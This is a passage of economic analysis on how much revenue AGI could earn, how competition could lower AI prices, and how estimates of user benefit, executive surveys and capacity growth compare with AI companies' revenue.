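AGI could bring in far more than today's AI because it could do work that companies now pay people to do. If workers receive about 60 percent of world output, they earn about $72 trillion a year. An AGI that did a tenth of that work for a third of the pay would bring in $2.4 trillion a year and save its customers $4.8 trillion. Before running costs, that revenue would cover all of 2026's investment in about four months.

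But those earnings would be as vulnerable to competition as the earnings of today's models. If rivals pushed the price down to a tenth, revenue from the same work would fall to $240 billion a year, and customers would save almost $7 trillion. Developers could make up the difference by selling ten times as much work, but they would have to build the data centres for it and persuade businesses to reorganise. A company with a lead of several years would face much less pressure to cut its prices.

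Some evidence already suggests that users gain more from AI than its developers earn. Cunningham and colleagues cite online experiments in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) used people's choices to estimate how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The estimated benefit to users, beyond what they paid, was substantially larger than AI companies' revenue. But people may find it hard to price a free service they use every day, and the value they place on it may include entertainment and convenience that add nothing to measured productivity.

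Businesses report much smaller effects. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

Falling prices can also hide how much more work AI is doing. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* describes a 2026 paper which finds that the AI sector's capacity is more than doubling each year, while conventional statistics show slow growth in its revenue. If capacity doubles and its price halves, revenue stays the same, although customers can get twice as much work done. But capacity only measures how much work AI systems could do, and the benefit depends on what people use them for.
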